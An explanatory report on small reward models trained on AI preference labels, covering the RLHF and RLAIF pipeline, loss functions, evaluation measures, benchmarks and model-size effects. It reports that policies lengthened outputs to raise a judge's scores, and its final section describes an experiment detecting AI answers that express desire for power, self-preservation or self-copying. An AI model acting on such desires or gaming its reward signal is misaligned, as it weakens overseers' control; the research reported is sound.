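# How well small reward models trained on AI preference labels tell responses apart

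## What is a reward model trained on AI preference labels?

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use reward models to train chat systems. A language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the policy more likely to write responses like those that scored well. The reward model is usually also a language model, adapted to output a score instead of text. It learns from preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label marking the better one. At first people provided these labels. Since late 2022 developers have also used AI systems to provide them, often systems much larger than the reward model being trained.

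The older method, which uses human preference labels, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. AI labelling changes only the source of the preferences. RLHF is now used alongside reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a maths answer or runs the tests for a piece of code. No such program can check whether advice is tactful or an explanation clear, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason why reward models still matter.

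### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that gives safe advice. The developer first collects prompts, some from people and some from a language model. One prompt is "My neighbour's dog barks all night. How do I make it stop?" The developer samples two responses to it from a language model. Response A suggests talking to the neighbour, keeping a log of the noise and complaining to the council if nothing changes. Response B suggests slipping a sedative into the dog's food.

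The AI labeller, a second language model, now gets a multiple-choice question containing the prompt, both responses under the letters (A) and (B), and a written principle, for instance that the less harmful response is better. The question ends where the answer should come. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the developer can read off the probabilities of the two letters without having the model write an answer. Suppose these are 0.72 for (A) and 0.08 for (B), with the rest spread over other tokens. Dividing each by their sum, 0.80, gives the label, which is 0.9 for (A) and 0.1 for (B).

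The developer then trains a reward model on the answers to many thousands of such questions. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the policy receives the dog prompt and writes a response that no labeller has seen. The reward model scores the response, and an update makes it more or less likely according to the score.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced this procedure at the AI company Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm, so they limited human input on harmlessness to sixteen written principles and a few worked examples. Each comparison used one principle drawn at random, because using several principles gave a more robust reward model than using only one. Their reward model, which they call a preference model, learned harmlessness from 182,831 comparisons labeled by AI, but helpfulness from 135,296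 labeled by humans.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared AI labels with human labels on the same tasks in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. (Bai and colleagues named the method RLAIF, short for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) Human judges liked the policies trained with each kind of label equally well for summaries and for helpful dialogue. Because the order of the two responses can sway the AI labeller's answer, Lee and colleagues asked every question twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the probabilities.

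The third early landmark is the dataset from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), for which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored four responses to each of 63,967 prompts. It scored them from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written rationale. Each request included all four responses so that GPT-4 would score them by the same standard. To turn the scores into preference pairs, a widely used version of the dataset takes the response with the highest overall score as the better one and picks one of the other three at random as the worse.

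### From labels to scores

*Skywork-Reward* (2024) builds a reward model in the usual way. It takes a finished chat model and removes the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into next-token probabilities. A new layer, random at the start, replaces it and outputs one number. The resulting model reads and scores one response at a time, and scores are compared only in the training loss.

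That loss rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the two scores. Then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of −1 gives 0.27. If the label simply names A as the better response, the loss for the pair is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

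Suppose the half-trained reward model scores the sensible dog advice at 1.5 and the sedative advice at 0.5. The margin is 1, the implied probability is 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be about 1.31 and the correction to the network would be stronger.

The labeller in the example gave A a probability of 0.9. This is a soft label, whereas a hard label would be 1 or 0. The loss uses the soft label to weight the two possible outcomes: −0.9 log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.1 log σ(r(B) − r(A)). The difference between hard and soft labels matters more as the margin grows.

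| Margin r(A) − r(B) | Implied P(A beats B) | Loss, hard label (A = 1) | Loss, soft label (A = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

With a hard label, a wider margin between the two scores always lowers the loss, so training pushes the scores apart for as long as it runs. A soft label sets a target margin. If the labeller gives one response a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, and rises beyond it. If the labeller's probabilities are nearly equal, training pushes the scores to be nearly equal too.

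Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones, judging by the quality of the trained policies' responses. They suspect this is because the labeller's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers to which it gave 90 per cent were right roughly nine times in ten. The advantage disappears when the labeller first writes out its reasoning, because the reasoning usually settles on one option and the probability of that option then lands near 1, however difficult the case. They therefore clamped these labels to between 40 and 60 per cent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this caps the target margin at about 0.4, compared with 4.6 for a label of 99 per cent. Without the clamp, the trained policies drifted towards more extreme responses.

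### Scores compare responses to one prompt

Add 10 to the score of every response to the dog prompt. The sensible advice now has 11.5 and the sedative 10.5, the margin is still 1, and the probability and the loss are exactly what they were. In general, for any constant c that depends on the prompt alone,

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B).

So the training data contain no information about c. A trained network still produces some offset for each prompt, but the loss does not determine it. If a reward model gives 3.1 to an answer about dogs and 0.4 to an answer about tax law, the first answer is not necessarily better than the second, or even good. Training makes the scores meaningful only for ranking responses to the same prompt. A reward model's discrimination is its ability to rank the better of those responses above the worse.

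Unlike adding a constant to every score, doubling every score changes the implied preference probabilities, because it doubles every margin. The spread of scores within a prompt is therefore meaningful, at least to the extent that the labels were soft and calibrated.

### What developers do with the scores

The simpler use is best-of-N, in which the policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the top one. This selection does not change the policy. Developers can use the method to answer users or to produce training data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how some developers fine-tune the policy on the selected responses.

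The other use is policy training proper, in which the score drives reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues' set-up is a plain instance. The policy writes a response token by token and receives a reward of zero at every step until the last, where it receives the reward model's score. One number has to stand for the merits of the whole text. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts, is

(1 − β) × (expected score) − β × (KL distance from the starting policy),

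with β at 0.05 in their runs. A per-prompt constant does no harm here either, because it raises the expected score of every possible policy by the same amount.

KL distance (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting policy. For one prompt, it is the average of log(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting policy) over responses that the trained policy writes. It is zero if the two policies are identical. Suppose only the two dog responses exist, the starting policy gives each half the time, and the trained policy gives the sensible one 90 per cent of the time. The KL distance is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the two scores differ by 1, the move adds 0.4 to the first term of the objective, and the second term subtracts 0.02, so a β of 0.05 restrains the policy only lightly. The penalty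 is meant to keep the policy away from text that the reward model scores highly but people would find poor or unnatural. Lambert argues more generally that training needs this sort of restraint because the reward is at best a proxy for the real objective.

The reward model is most likely to fail where the policy writes responses unlike any in the preference pairs, so it matters which model wrote the pairs. Responses are on-policy if they come from the policy being trained and off-policy if they come from other models. UltraFeedback is off-policy for nearly everyone who uses it, because Cui and colleagues drew its responses from a pool of 17 models, from GPT-4 down to a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, to get variety. Bai and colleagues instead used the same model to write the pairs and to start the reinforcement learning, because they suspected that a reward model does better on responses that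 resemble its training data. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares the two kinds of data. It uses UltraFeedback's own pairs as the off-policy set and samples the current policy twice on each of the same prompts for the on-policy set. One ranking model, PairRM, labels both sets, so a difference in results cannot come from a difference in labellers.

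On-policy data become off-policy during training because every update moves the policy a little further from the model that generated the pairs. Lee and colleagues describe the reward model as growing "stale" as this happens. A developer can periodically collect new pairs from the latest policy and train a new reward model, but this takes time.

### Why use a small model at all

A large labeller that can tell which response is better could also score the policy's responses directly. Lee and colleagues tested this by having the labeller rate each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, with no reward model. On summaries, human annotators preferred the resulting policy 60 per cent of the time over one trained through a reward model with a labeller of the same size. They suggest two possible reasons. The reward model may not fully capture the labeller's judgement, and it may become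 less accurate as the policy moves away from the early responses it was fitted to, a problem the labeller doesn't have. To save computation, however, they used only the smallest of their three labellers.

The main argument for training a smaller copy of the labeller is that it saves computation. The labeller judges a fixed set of pairs once, and any number of later training runs can reuse its answers, whereas the reward model has to score every response that the policy writes in every run. Bai and colleagues' data included some 183,000 AI-labelled comparisons, but they assembled nearly 1.3 million prompts for reinforcement learning, each needing at least one scored response per pass. As a rough rule, the computation needed to read a text grows in proportion to a network's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), so a model with 6.4 billion parameters needs about a twenty-seventh of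 the computation that a 175-billion model would need to score a response. A labeller that writes out its reasoning needs even more. Lee and colleagues conclude that a very large labeller need not be prohibitively expensive, since it isn't used during the reinforcement learning. They also call the arrangement distillation, the machine learning term for training a smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

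In this report, a reward model is small relative to the AI labeller that labelled its training data or to the policy whose responses it scores. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) used a 175-billion-parameter labeller and trained reward models of five sizes on its labels, from 6.4 billion to 175 billion parameters. The 6.4-billion-parameter model was small beside that labeller, but today it would be near the top of the compact range, which runs from about 0.1 to 8 billion. Liu and colleagues' eight models cover most of that range, from 0.6 to 8 billion, although they do not learn from AI preferences alone, because their labels come from people and language models together. Reward models can also be much larger. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) uses as one of its baselines a 72-billion-parameter model that the Qwen group first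 trained on 15 million preference pairs from public forums and then fine-tuned on 100,000 from UltraFeedback.

### Three meanings of "good"

Researchers can judge such a model by whether it agrees with its labeller, whether it agrees with people or with checkable facts, and whether a policy trained with it is good. A model that does well on one of these measures may do poorly on another.

A reward model trained on AI preference labels can agree with its labeller and still be wrong. For example, the labeller might prefer a long, confident, wrong response about the boiling point of water at high altitude to a short, correct one. A reward model that also scores the wrong response higher has successfully distilled the labeller's preference, including the mistake. Its usefulness depends on how often the labeller makes such mistakes, which agreement with the labeller doesn't measure.

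A reward model's agreement with people also doesn't determine how well it works in training. The pairs in a test set are a fixed sample, and the policy will write responses unlike any of them. Lee and colleagues found that, of two reward models for summaries, the one that agreed more often with human preferences produced the worse policy. They concluded that people can judge a reward model's usefulness only by running the reinforcement learning and having people evaluate the resulting policy.

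## How is its ability to tell responses apart measured?

To test how well a reward model tells responses apart, researchers need preference pairs that the model has not trained on. Each pair has a reference label for the better response, which may come from people, another AI system or a check such as running a program. The reward model scores both responses, and the researchers compare the scores with the label. Several measures can summarise the results, and a model can do well on some and badly on others.

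### Four measures on one small test

Suppose a test contains four prompts, each with one good response and three worse ones. Pairing the good response with each of the worse ones gives three pairs per prompt, or twelve in all. An invented reward model produces these scores:

| Prompt | Good response | Worse responses | Margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barking dog | 1.5 | 0.5, −0.3, −1.0 | 1.0, 1.8, 2.5 |
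| Boiling water at altitude | 0.8 | 1.2, 0.2, −0.6 | −0.4, 0.6, 1.4 |
| Tax deadline | 3.0 | 2.8, 1.0, 0.4 | 0.2, 2.0, 2.6 |
| Letter of apology | −0.5 | 0.7, −0.9, −2.0 | −1.2, 0.4, 1.5 |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Here it is 10 out of 12, or 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The measure ignores the margin between the two scores, so the narrow win on the tax prompt (0.2) counts as much as the widest one (2.6). It also depends on the pairs as much as on the model. If the researcher replaced the worse responses with gibberish, almost any reward model would score close to 100 per cent.

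The mean margin, 1.03 here, takes the size of score differences into account, but it is hard to compare between models because each model has its own scale. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, plotted the scores of many reward models and found distributions of very different shapes and widths, few of them centred on zero. A few easy pairs with huge margins can also raise the mean enough to hide many pairs that the model narrowly gets wrong.

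Calibration matters for the preference probabilities implied by a reward model's margins, as it does for the labeller's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists calibration error, the gap between the predicted probability and the observed preference, among its metrics for RLHF systems. To estimate it, the researcher groups the pairs by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with the share the model gets right. In the example, five pairs have a probability below 0.75. Their average is 0.62, and the model is right on four of them (80 per cent). The other seven average 0.85, and the model is right on six (86 per cent). Weighted by group size, the average gap is about 7 points, though with twelve pairs most of that could be luck. Good calibration doesn't show that a model can tell responses apart. A model that gives every response the same score can't do so, yet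 it is perfectly calibrated, because it predicts 0.5 for every pair and will be right half the time if a coin breaks the ties.

Best-of-N selection tests whether the top-scored response is the good one. The invented model succeeds on the dog and tax prompts and fails on the other two, so it scores 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Mistakes in ranking the other responses don't count, which makes sense if the developer will only use the top one.

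Doubling every score in the example changes two of the four results:

| Measure | Scores as given | All scores doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 83% | 83% |
| Mean margin | 1.03 | 2.07 |
| Average probability given to the higher-scored response | 76% | 87% |
| Good response picked from four | 50% | 50% |

The model's accuracy is unchanged, but its predicted probabilities have gone from too low on average to too high.

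Researchers can also measure best-of-N selection on real tasks, without a prepared list of good and bad responses. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, sampled 16 answers to each question from an 8-billion-parameter language model, had each reward model pick one, and marked the picks on standard tests of maths, code and other skills. They deliberately chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that the reward models had little to choose between. A best-of-N result therefore depends on the model that wrote the responses as well as on the reward model.

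### How precise is an accuracy figure?

A test set is a sample of the pairs a researcher could have used, so the measured accuracy is off by some amount of luck. For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 70 per cent accuracy on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.0145 and the 95 per cent confidence interval extends 2.8 points either way, from 67.2 to 72.8 per cent. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many pairs. At the same accuracy, the interval extends 7 points either way with 160 pairs and nearly 16 with 33, and some benchmarks have parts that small.

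The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but each good response in the example appears in three of the twelve pairs, so a model that underrates that response may get all three wrong. It is safer to treat the prompt as the unit, for instance by recomputing the accuracy on many random resamples of whole prompts.

Comparing two models on the same pairs requires a different calculation, McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose model A gets 720 of 1,000 pairs right and model B gets 700, with A alone right on 40 pairs and B alone on 20. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one that was right on any of these 60 pairs, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur only a little over 1 per cent of the time. So A is probably better, even though the 2-point difference would have an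 interval of 4 points either way, and look like noise, if the results were treated as coming from two separate samples. If the same totals came from 210 pairs that only A got right and 190 that only B got right, a split that uneven would occur about a third of the time, and the evidence for A would be weak. The test requires the result on each pair, so it can't be done from a leaderboard that publishes only totals.

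### Picking one of four

To pick the good response out of four, a reward model has to score it above all three others. If the model gets each comparison right 80 per cent of the time and the comparisons are independent, it gets all three right about 51 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). So a model that scores 51 per cent on a best-of-four test may be no worse than one that scores 80 per cent on pairs.

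The three comparisons in the best-of-four test aren't independent, because they all involve the same good response. Random scores put the good response first 25 per cent of the time, since each of the four is equally likely to come first, whereas three independent coin tosses would all succeed only 12.5 per cent of the time. A model with 80 per cent accuracy per pair could score anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent on the best-of-four test. It would score 40 per cent if it never got more than one comparison wrong on the same prompt, and 80 per cent if it got all three wrong on some prompts and none wrong on the rest. If each response's score is its true quality plus normally distributed noise, and the worse responses are equally bad, the model would score about 61 per cent.

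The invented model got two comparisons wrong, on different prompts, and each error made it pick a worse response for that prompt. If both errors had been on the apology prompt, its pairwise accuracy would still be 83 per cent, but it would have picked the good response for three of the four prompts instead of two.

### Whose labels count as right?

All these measures treat the reference labels as correct. When people provide the labels, they often disagree with one another, and no model can agree with all of them. Lambert and colleagues therefore put the ceiling on several older human-labelled test sets at 60 to 70 per cent, so a reward model that scores 68 per cent on such a set may have almost no room to improve. Labels based on checkable facts avoid this ceiling, but only some tasks have checkable answers. AI labels are cheap and can cover any task, but if the same AI system labelled both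 the training pairs and the test pairs, the test measures only agreement with that system.

Some arithmetic connects agreement with the labeller to agreement with people. Suppose the labeller agrees with people on 80 per cent of pairs, the reward model agrees with the labeller on 90 per cent, and the two kinds of disagreement are independent. The reward model agrees with people when both links hold, or when both fail, since with only two possible answers a second reversal restores the first:

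0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The reward model's accuracy can be anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent if its disagreements with the labeller are not independent of the labeller's errors. It is 90 per cent if the model disagrees only where the labeller is wrong, and 70 per cent if it disagrees only where the labeller is right.

One project, *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), published enough numbers to check the assumption. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model, How2Judge, as a low-cost judge of how-to instructions written by language models. The training data were 73,000 yes-or-no verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-5 on whether the instructions, compared with a reference procedure, contained a critical failure, such as a missing step that would prevent the reader from reaching the goal. How2Judge judges one text instead of comparing two, but the arithmetic is the same. Three people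 also judged 200 examples. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 83.0 per cent of them, How2Judge agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5 per cent, and How2Judge agreed with the human majority on 80.5 per cent.

If How2Judge's disagreements with GPT-5 were independent of GPT-5's errors, How2Judge would match the human majority on 0.83 × 0.905 + 0.17 × 0.095, or 76.7 per cent, of examples. It matched on 161 of 200, or 80.5 per cent. GPT-5 was wrong, by the human majority, on 34 of the 200 examples, and How2Judge disagreed with GPT-5 on 19. How2Judge's 161 matches mean that 7 of those 19 disagreements were on examples GPT-5 got wrong and 12 were on examples it got right. How2Judge therefore disagreed with GPT-5 on 21 per cent of GPT-5's errors but on only 7 per cent of its correct verdicts. If the 19 disagreements had fallen at random, the chance of 7 or more landing on GPT-5's errors would have been about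 one in forty.

So the errors don't look independent, though 19 disagreements are weak evidence. A plausible explanation is that GPT-5's errors cluster on borderline cases, where a slightly different judge could easily reach the opposite verdict. How2Judge still repeated 27 of GPT-5's 34 errors. These data don't show which judge is more accurate overall. GPT-5 alone was right 12 times and How2Judge alone 7 times, but 19 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. The human labels are uncertain too. Each annotator agreed with the others only 85 to 88 per cent of the time, even after Chang and colleagues had rewritten the training materials and screened out annotators who misunderstood the task.

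### What the main benchmarks contain

Most published figures for reward models come from a handful of shared benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released the earliest widely used one, RewardBench, in 2024. Its four main sections hold 2,985 pairs of responses. The chat section contrasts responses from strong and weak models. The hard chat section includes responses that read well but answer a slightly different question. The safety section covers both harmful requests, where a refusal is better, and harmless ones that contain alarming words, where an answer is better. In the reasoning section, the correct and faulty programs often differ by only one or two tokens. A fifth section reuses some 17,200 pairs from older test sets and has half the weight of each of the others. The model scores each response separately. The final score is a weighted average of the section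 scores, so one of the 358 chat pairs affects it about as much as four of the 1,431 reasoning pairs.

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model confuses style with substance. As *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it, each of about 1,330 prompts has a better and a worse response, each written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the better response with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The better response has the plainer style in the three "hard" comparisons, the same style in the three "normal" ones, and the more elaborate style in the three "easy" ones. A rule that always picks the more elaborate response, and guesses at random when the styles match, would average 100 per cent on the easy comparisons, 50 on the normal ones and 0 on the hard ones, or 50 overall. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly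 40 reward models, and even the best barely beat chance on the hard comparisons, but one 8-billion-parameter model from 2025 gets 86.5 per cent of them right.

Other benchmarks differ mainly in where their labels come from. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. One uses votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The other uses right and wrong answers to questions from five existing tests, including competition maths and graduate-level science. They computed 12 metrics across 12 domains to learn which metrics best predict the outcome of policy training.

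*JudgeBench* (2024) also relies on objective correctness. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it has 350 difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and the reward models in the original study scored between 59 and 64 per cent. With only 350 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the test could hardly rank these models. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing in 2024, but reasoning models have since scored above 85 per cent.

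*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on more than 49 kinds of real-world request, using lists of responses as well as the usual pairs. To get credit for a list, a model must score the best response above every other one (*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, 2025). An AI judge supplied the preferences, so a high score partly reflects agreement with that judge.

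RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one correct response and three wrong ones. The source of its labels varies by domain. For factual accuracy, GPT-4o sorted the responses and Anthropic's Claude checked the result. Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30 per cent of items on which the two differed. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, small programs check compliance. For maths, the answer key was the answer given by most samples from strong models, and people then verified every item.

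The Ties domain, one of six in RewardBench 2, scores margins as well as rankings. It uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model gets full marks only if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the lowest correct score and the highest wrong score is larger than the spread among the correct scores. If "red" gets 2.0, "green" 1.7 and "brown" 0.5, the gap is 1.2 and the spread is 0.3, so the model passes. If "green" gets 0.8 instead, the ranking is still right, but the gap is 0.3 and the spread is 1.2, so the model fails. Reinforcement learning on these scores would push the policy harder to choose "red" over "green" than to choose "green" over the incorrect "brown".

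Most of these tests use chat-length responses, but *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on research reports that AI agents compiled from the web, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Its 331 items consist of 160 pairs, 138 triplets and 33 quadruplets of reports. Two AI judges scored the reports against detailed rubrics, and annotators who had or were studying for doctorates removed items where their own assessment was completely different from the judges'. The benchmark scores models separately on picking the best report and on putting all the reports in the right order. Random guessing gets the full order right 1 time in 6 for triplets and 1 time in 24 for quadruplets.

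General language models acting as judges scored highest on this benchmark. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 78.9 per cent, against 63.8 for the best conventional reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from the same family as one of the two labellers, but judges from other families scored within two points of it. The quadruplet results need more caution, because the same 70-billion-parameter model picked the best of four reports 73 per cent of the time but the better of two only 66 per cent. On comparable reports, picking the best of four should be harder, because that report has to win three comparisons. The quadruplets may be easier, or the difference may be due to chance, since with 33 quadruplets the 73 per cent figure has a margin of error of 15 points either way.

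| Benchmark | Test items | Source of reference labels | What counts as correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs, plus older sets | Known flaws, with human verification | Better of two scores higher | 50% |
| RM-Bench | About 1,330 prompts, nine comparisons each | Correctness | Better of two scores higher, by style | 50% |
| PPE | Arena votes, and answers to five tests | People, and checkable answers | Twelve metrics | Varies |
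| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | Checkable answers | Better of two | 50% |
| RMB | Pairs and lists from over 49 scenarios | AI judge | Better of two, or best beats all others | 50% for pairs |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | Programs, AI judges and people | Best of four (separate rule for Ties) | 25% |
| DeepResearch RewardBench | 331 sets of two to four reports | AI-scored rubrics, checked by people | Best report on top, or full order right | 50% to 4% |

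### How RewardBench stopped separating good models

When RewardBench appeared, the best open model scored 89.0 on it. Within about a year, several scored above 93. To find out whether the newer models were better in general, Liu and colleagues, who developed the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, compared the RewardBench scores of 31 leading open reward models with their average scores on seven newer tests. Between about 80 and above 90 on RewardBench, a higher score did not reliably go with a higher average on the other tests. For example, one 8-billion-parameter model scores 93.1 on RewardBench and 64.7 on RM-Bench, while another scores 89.0 and 71.3.

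A likely cause is that developers had tuned their models and data to the test. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. Sampling error can't explain the result, because the margin of error for a score of 93 per cent on nearly 3,000 pairs is only about 1 point either way, so the gains on RewardBench itself were real.

Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 across 17 reward models that they had trained themselves. But those models ranged from very good to very bad, since some had deliberately been trained on reversed labels, and almost any two sensible tests would give terrible models low scores. The correlation was weaker among outside models, and they too suspect that developers had fitted their models to the older test. Both results are consistent with RewardBench still being useful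 for identifying bad reward models but no longer for ranking good ones. RewardBench 2 is harder, and leading models score 20 or more points lower on it, partly because picking one of four responses is harder than picking one of two.

### Protocol traps

A conventional reward model scores each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect it. Order can sway a language model that judges them side by side, as it can the AI labeller. A judge that always picks the first response would score 100 per cent on a test that always puts the better one first. The usual remedy, described in *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), is to ask twice with the order swapped, as Lee and colleagues did when labelling, and to record a tie if the two verdicts differ. The always-first judge would then get only ties. Its published score would depend on whether the researcher gives ties half credit,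 counts them as wrong or leaves them out, so results for judges are comparable only if ties are treated the same way.

A judge can also rate each response on its own, for example on a scale from 1 to 10. This removes the effect of order but creates many ties, because judges tend to give several responses the same rating. Malik and colleagues ran each judge both ways, with partial credit for ties, and reported the better result, which favors the judges because a reward model gets only one attempt. On research reports, language-model judges did better when they compared responses side by side than when they scored each alone, so part of their lead over reward models there may come from seeing all the candidates at once.

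A reward model that has learned only to favour length can score well on a test if the better responses are usually longer. To guard against this, RM-Bench deliberately varies the style of responses, and DeepResearch RewardBench includes only sets of reports whose lengths differ by no more than 10 per cent. A bias towards length may not show until someone trains another model to maximise the reward model's scores. When Chang and colleagues used How2Judge as a reward without a separate reward for matching the reference length, the policies' instructions grew to between 1.34 and 1.53 times that length, and their scores rose accordingly.

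Overlap with training data also inflates results. Some models that did well on RewardBench's older test sets had been trained on the training portions of the same datasets, so their scores partly reflect familiarity with the annotators and the kind of prompt. Reused prompts are a subtler problem. RM-Bench draws on RewardBench's prompts, and half of PPE comes from tests that developers also use to evaluate finished policies. If a reward model and a policy have both been tuned on such questions, a correlation between their scores doesn't show that one caused the other. To avoid this, Malik and colleagues took about 70 per cent of their prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and checked all the prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations.

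A reward model's test score can also depend on which models wrote the responses. Malik and colleagues gave reward models responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and found that each reward model tended to rank responses from its own base model, or a close relative, higher than other reward models did. The effect was small but statistically significant. A reward model built on Llama would therefore have an advantage on a test where Llama wrote most of the better responses, and a disadvantage where it wrote most of the worse ones. RewardBench 2 limits this bias by drawing its responses from 20 models.

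## How much does the size of the reward model matter?

Larger reward models usually tell responses apart better than smaller ones trained on the same preference pairs. In the closest comparison available for AI labels, a model with ten times as many parameters was about 3 percentage points more accurate. Better training data or a different base model (the language model a developer starts from) can improve accuracy by as much. An early experiment suggested a larger effect of size, with reward models of tens of billions of parameters barely able to learn some distinctions that a 175-billion-parameter one learned well.

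### One set of labels, five sizes

Kundu and colleagues ran that experiment at Anthropic for their 2023 paper *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They wanted a reward model that gives low scores to responses in which an AI assistant expresses any of five traits: a desire for power, a desire for self-preservation, a desire to copy itself, a taste for risk, or an insistence on having its own identity. A language model wrote just under 20,000 questions about each trait, such as "How would you like to become more influential?" A 6.4-billion-parameter assistant, which they had trained only part of the way, answered each question twice. The 175-billion-parameter labeller then compared the two answers under one of four written principles for that trait, and they used its probabilities as soft labels. They trained reward models with 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters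 on the same labelled pairs.

The test used nine sets of questions, written by language models, about these traits and related ones, such as wanting to keep one's options open. Eight sets supplied 1,000 questions each, and the ninth, about a desire for survival, supplied 953. A typical question presents a statement, for instance that the assistant ought to reshape politics and the economy to serve its own goals, and asks whether the assistant would say it. One answer, "Yes" or "No", is risky and the other is harmless. The reward model scores both, and the "harmless response win rate" is the share of questions on which the harmless answer scores higher, which is the same as pairwise accuracy. Guessing gives 50 per cent on the first eight sets and 45 per cent on the survival set, where some questions have several risky answers.

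Accuracy rose unevenly with size. The 52-billion-parameter model did reasonably well on risk-seeking and the desire for power but lagged on most of the other traits, and the 175-billion-parameter model was much better. Kundu and colleagues call this a "phase transition" and conclude that recognising the subtler traits requires more capable models.

They then replaced the trait-specific principles with nine general ones about the good of humanity, such as asking which response is less risky for humanity in the long run. One version changed only the principles and kept the original questions and responses. Another used 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits. On the nine trait tests, both versions were effective only at 175 billion parameters, and even at that size they preferred the harmless answer on the identity questions only about 60 per cent of the time.

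The small reward models trained on the humanity principles struggled with most of the traits but recognised ordinary harmfulness rather well. Kundu and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs for which four crowdworkers had all agreed on the less harmful response. Among the reward models trained on the trait-specific principles, the larger ones were better at recognising the traits but worse at recognising ordinary harm.

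The size of the model that wrote the training responses also mattered. Kundu and colleagues repeated the experiment with response writers of 22 and 175 billion parameters. The 175-billion-parameter reward model did best when trained on responses from the smallest writer. With the largest writer, reward models of every size stayed mediocre, so the jump disappeared. They tentatively suggest that two responses from a large writer often express the same idea in different words, so the labeller has to choose on wording and the reward model learns patterns unrelated to the trait. Sampling the large writer's responses more randomly made almost no difference, perhaps because it varied the wording and not the ideas. A larger reward model therefore helped only if the training pairs contained the distinction it was supposed to learn.

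### Is the jump real?

Sampling error is only about 3 points either way on 1,000 items, so it can't plausibly explain a large jump. But the experiment tested only five sizes, and the jump occurred across the widest gap between neighbouring sizes, from 52 to 175 billion parameters. That gap covers 1.75 of the 4.8 doublings between 6.4 and 175 billion, so even a trend that rose by the same amount with each doubling would make more than a third of its total rise there. Without a reward model of, say, 90 billion parameters, the data can't show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

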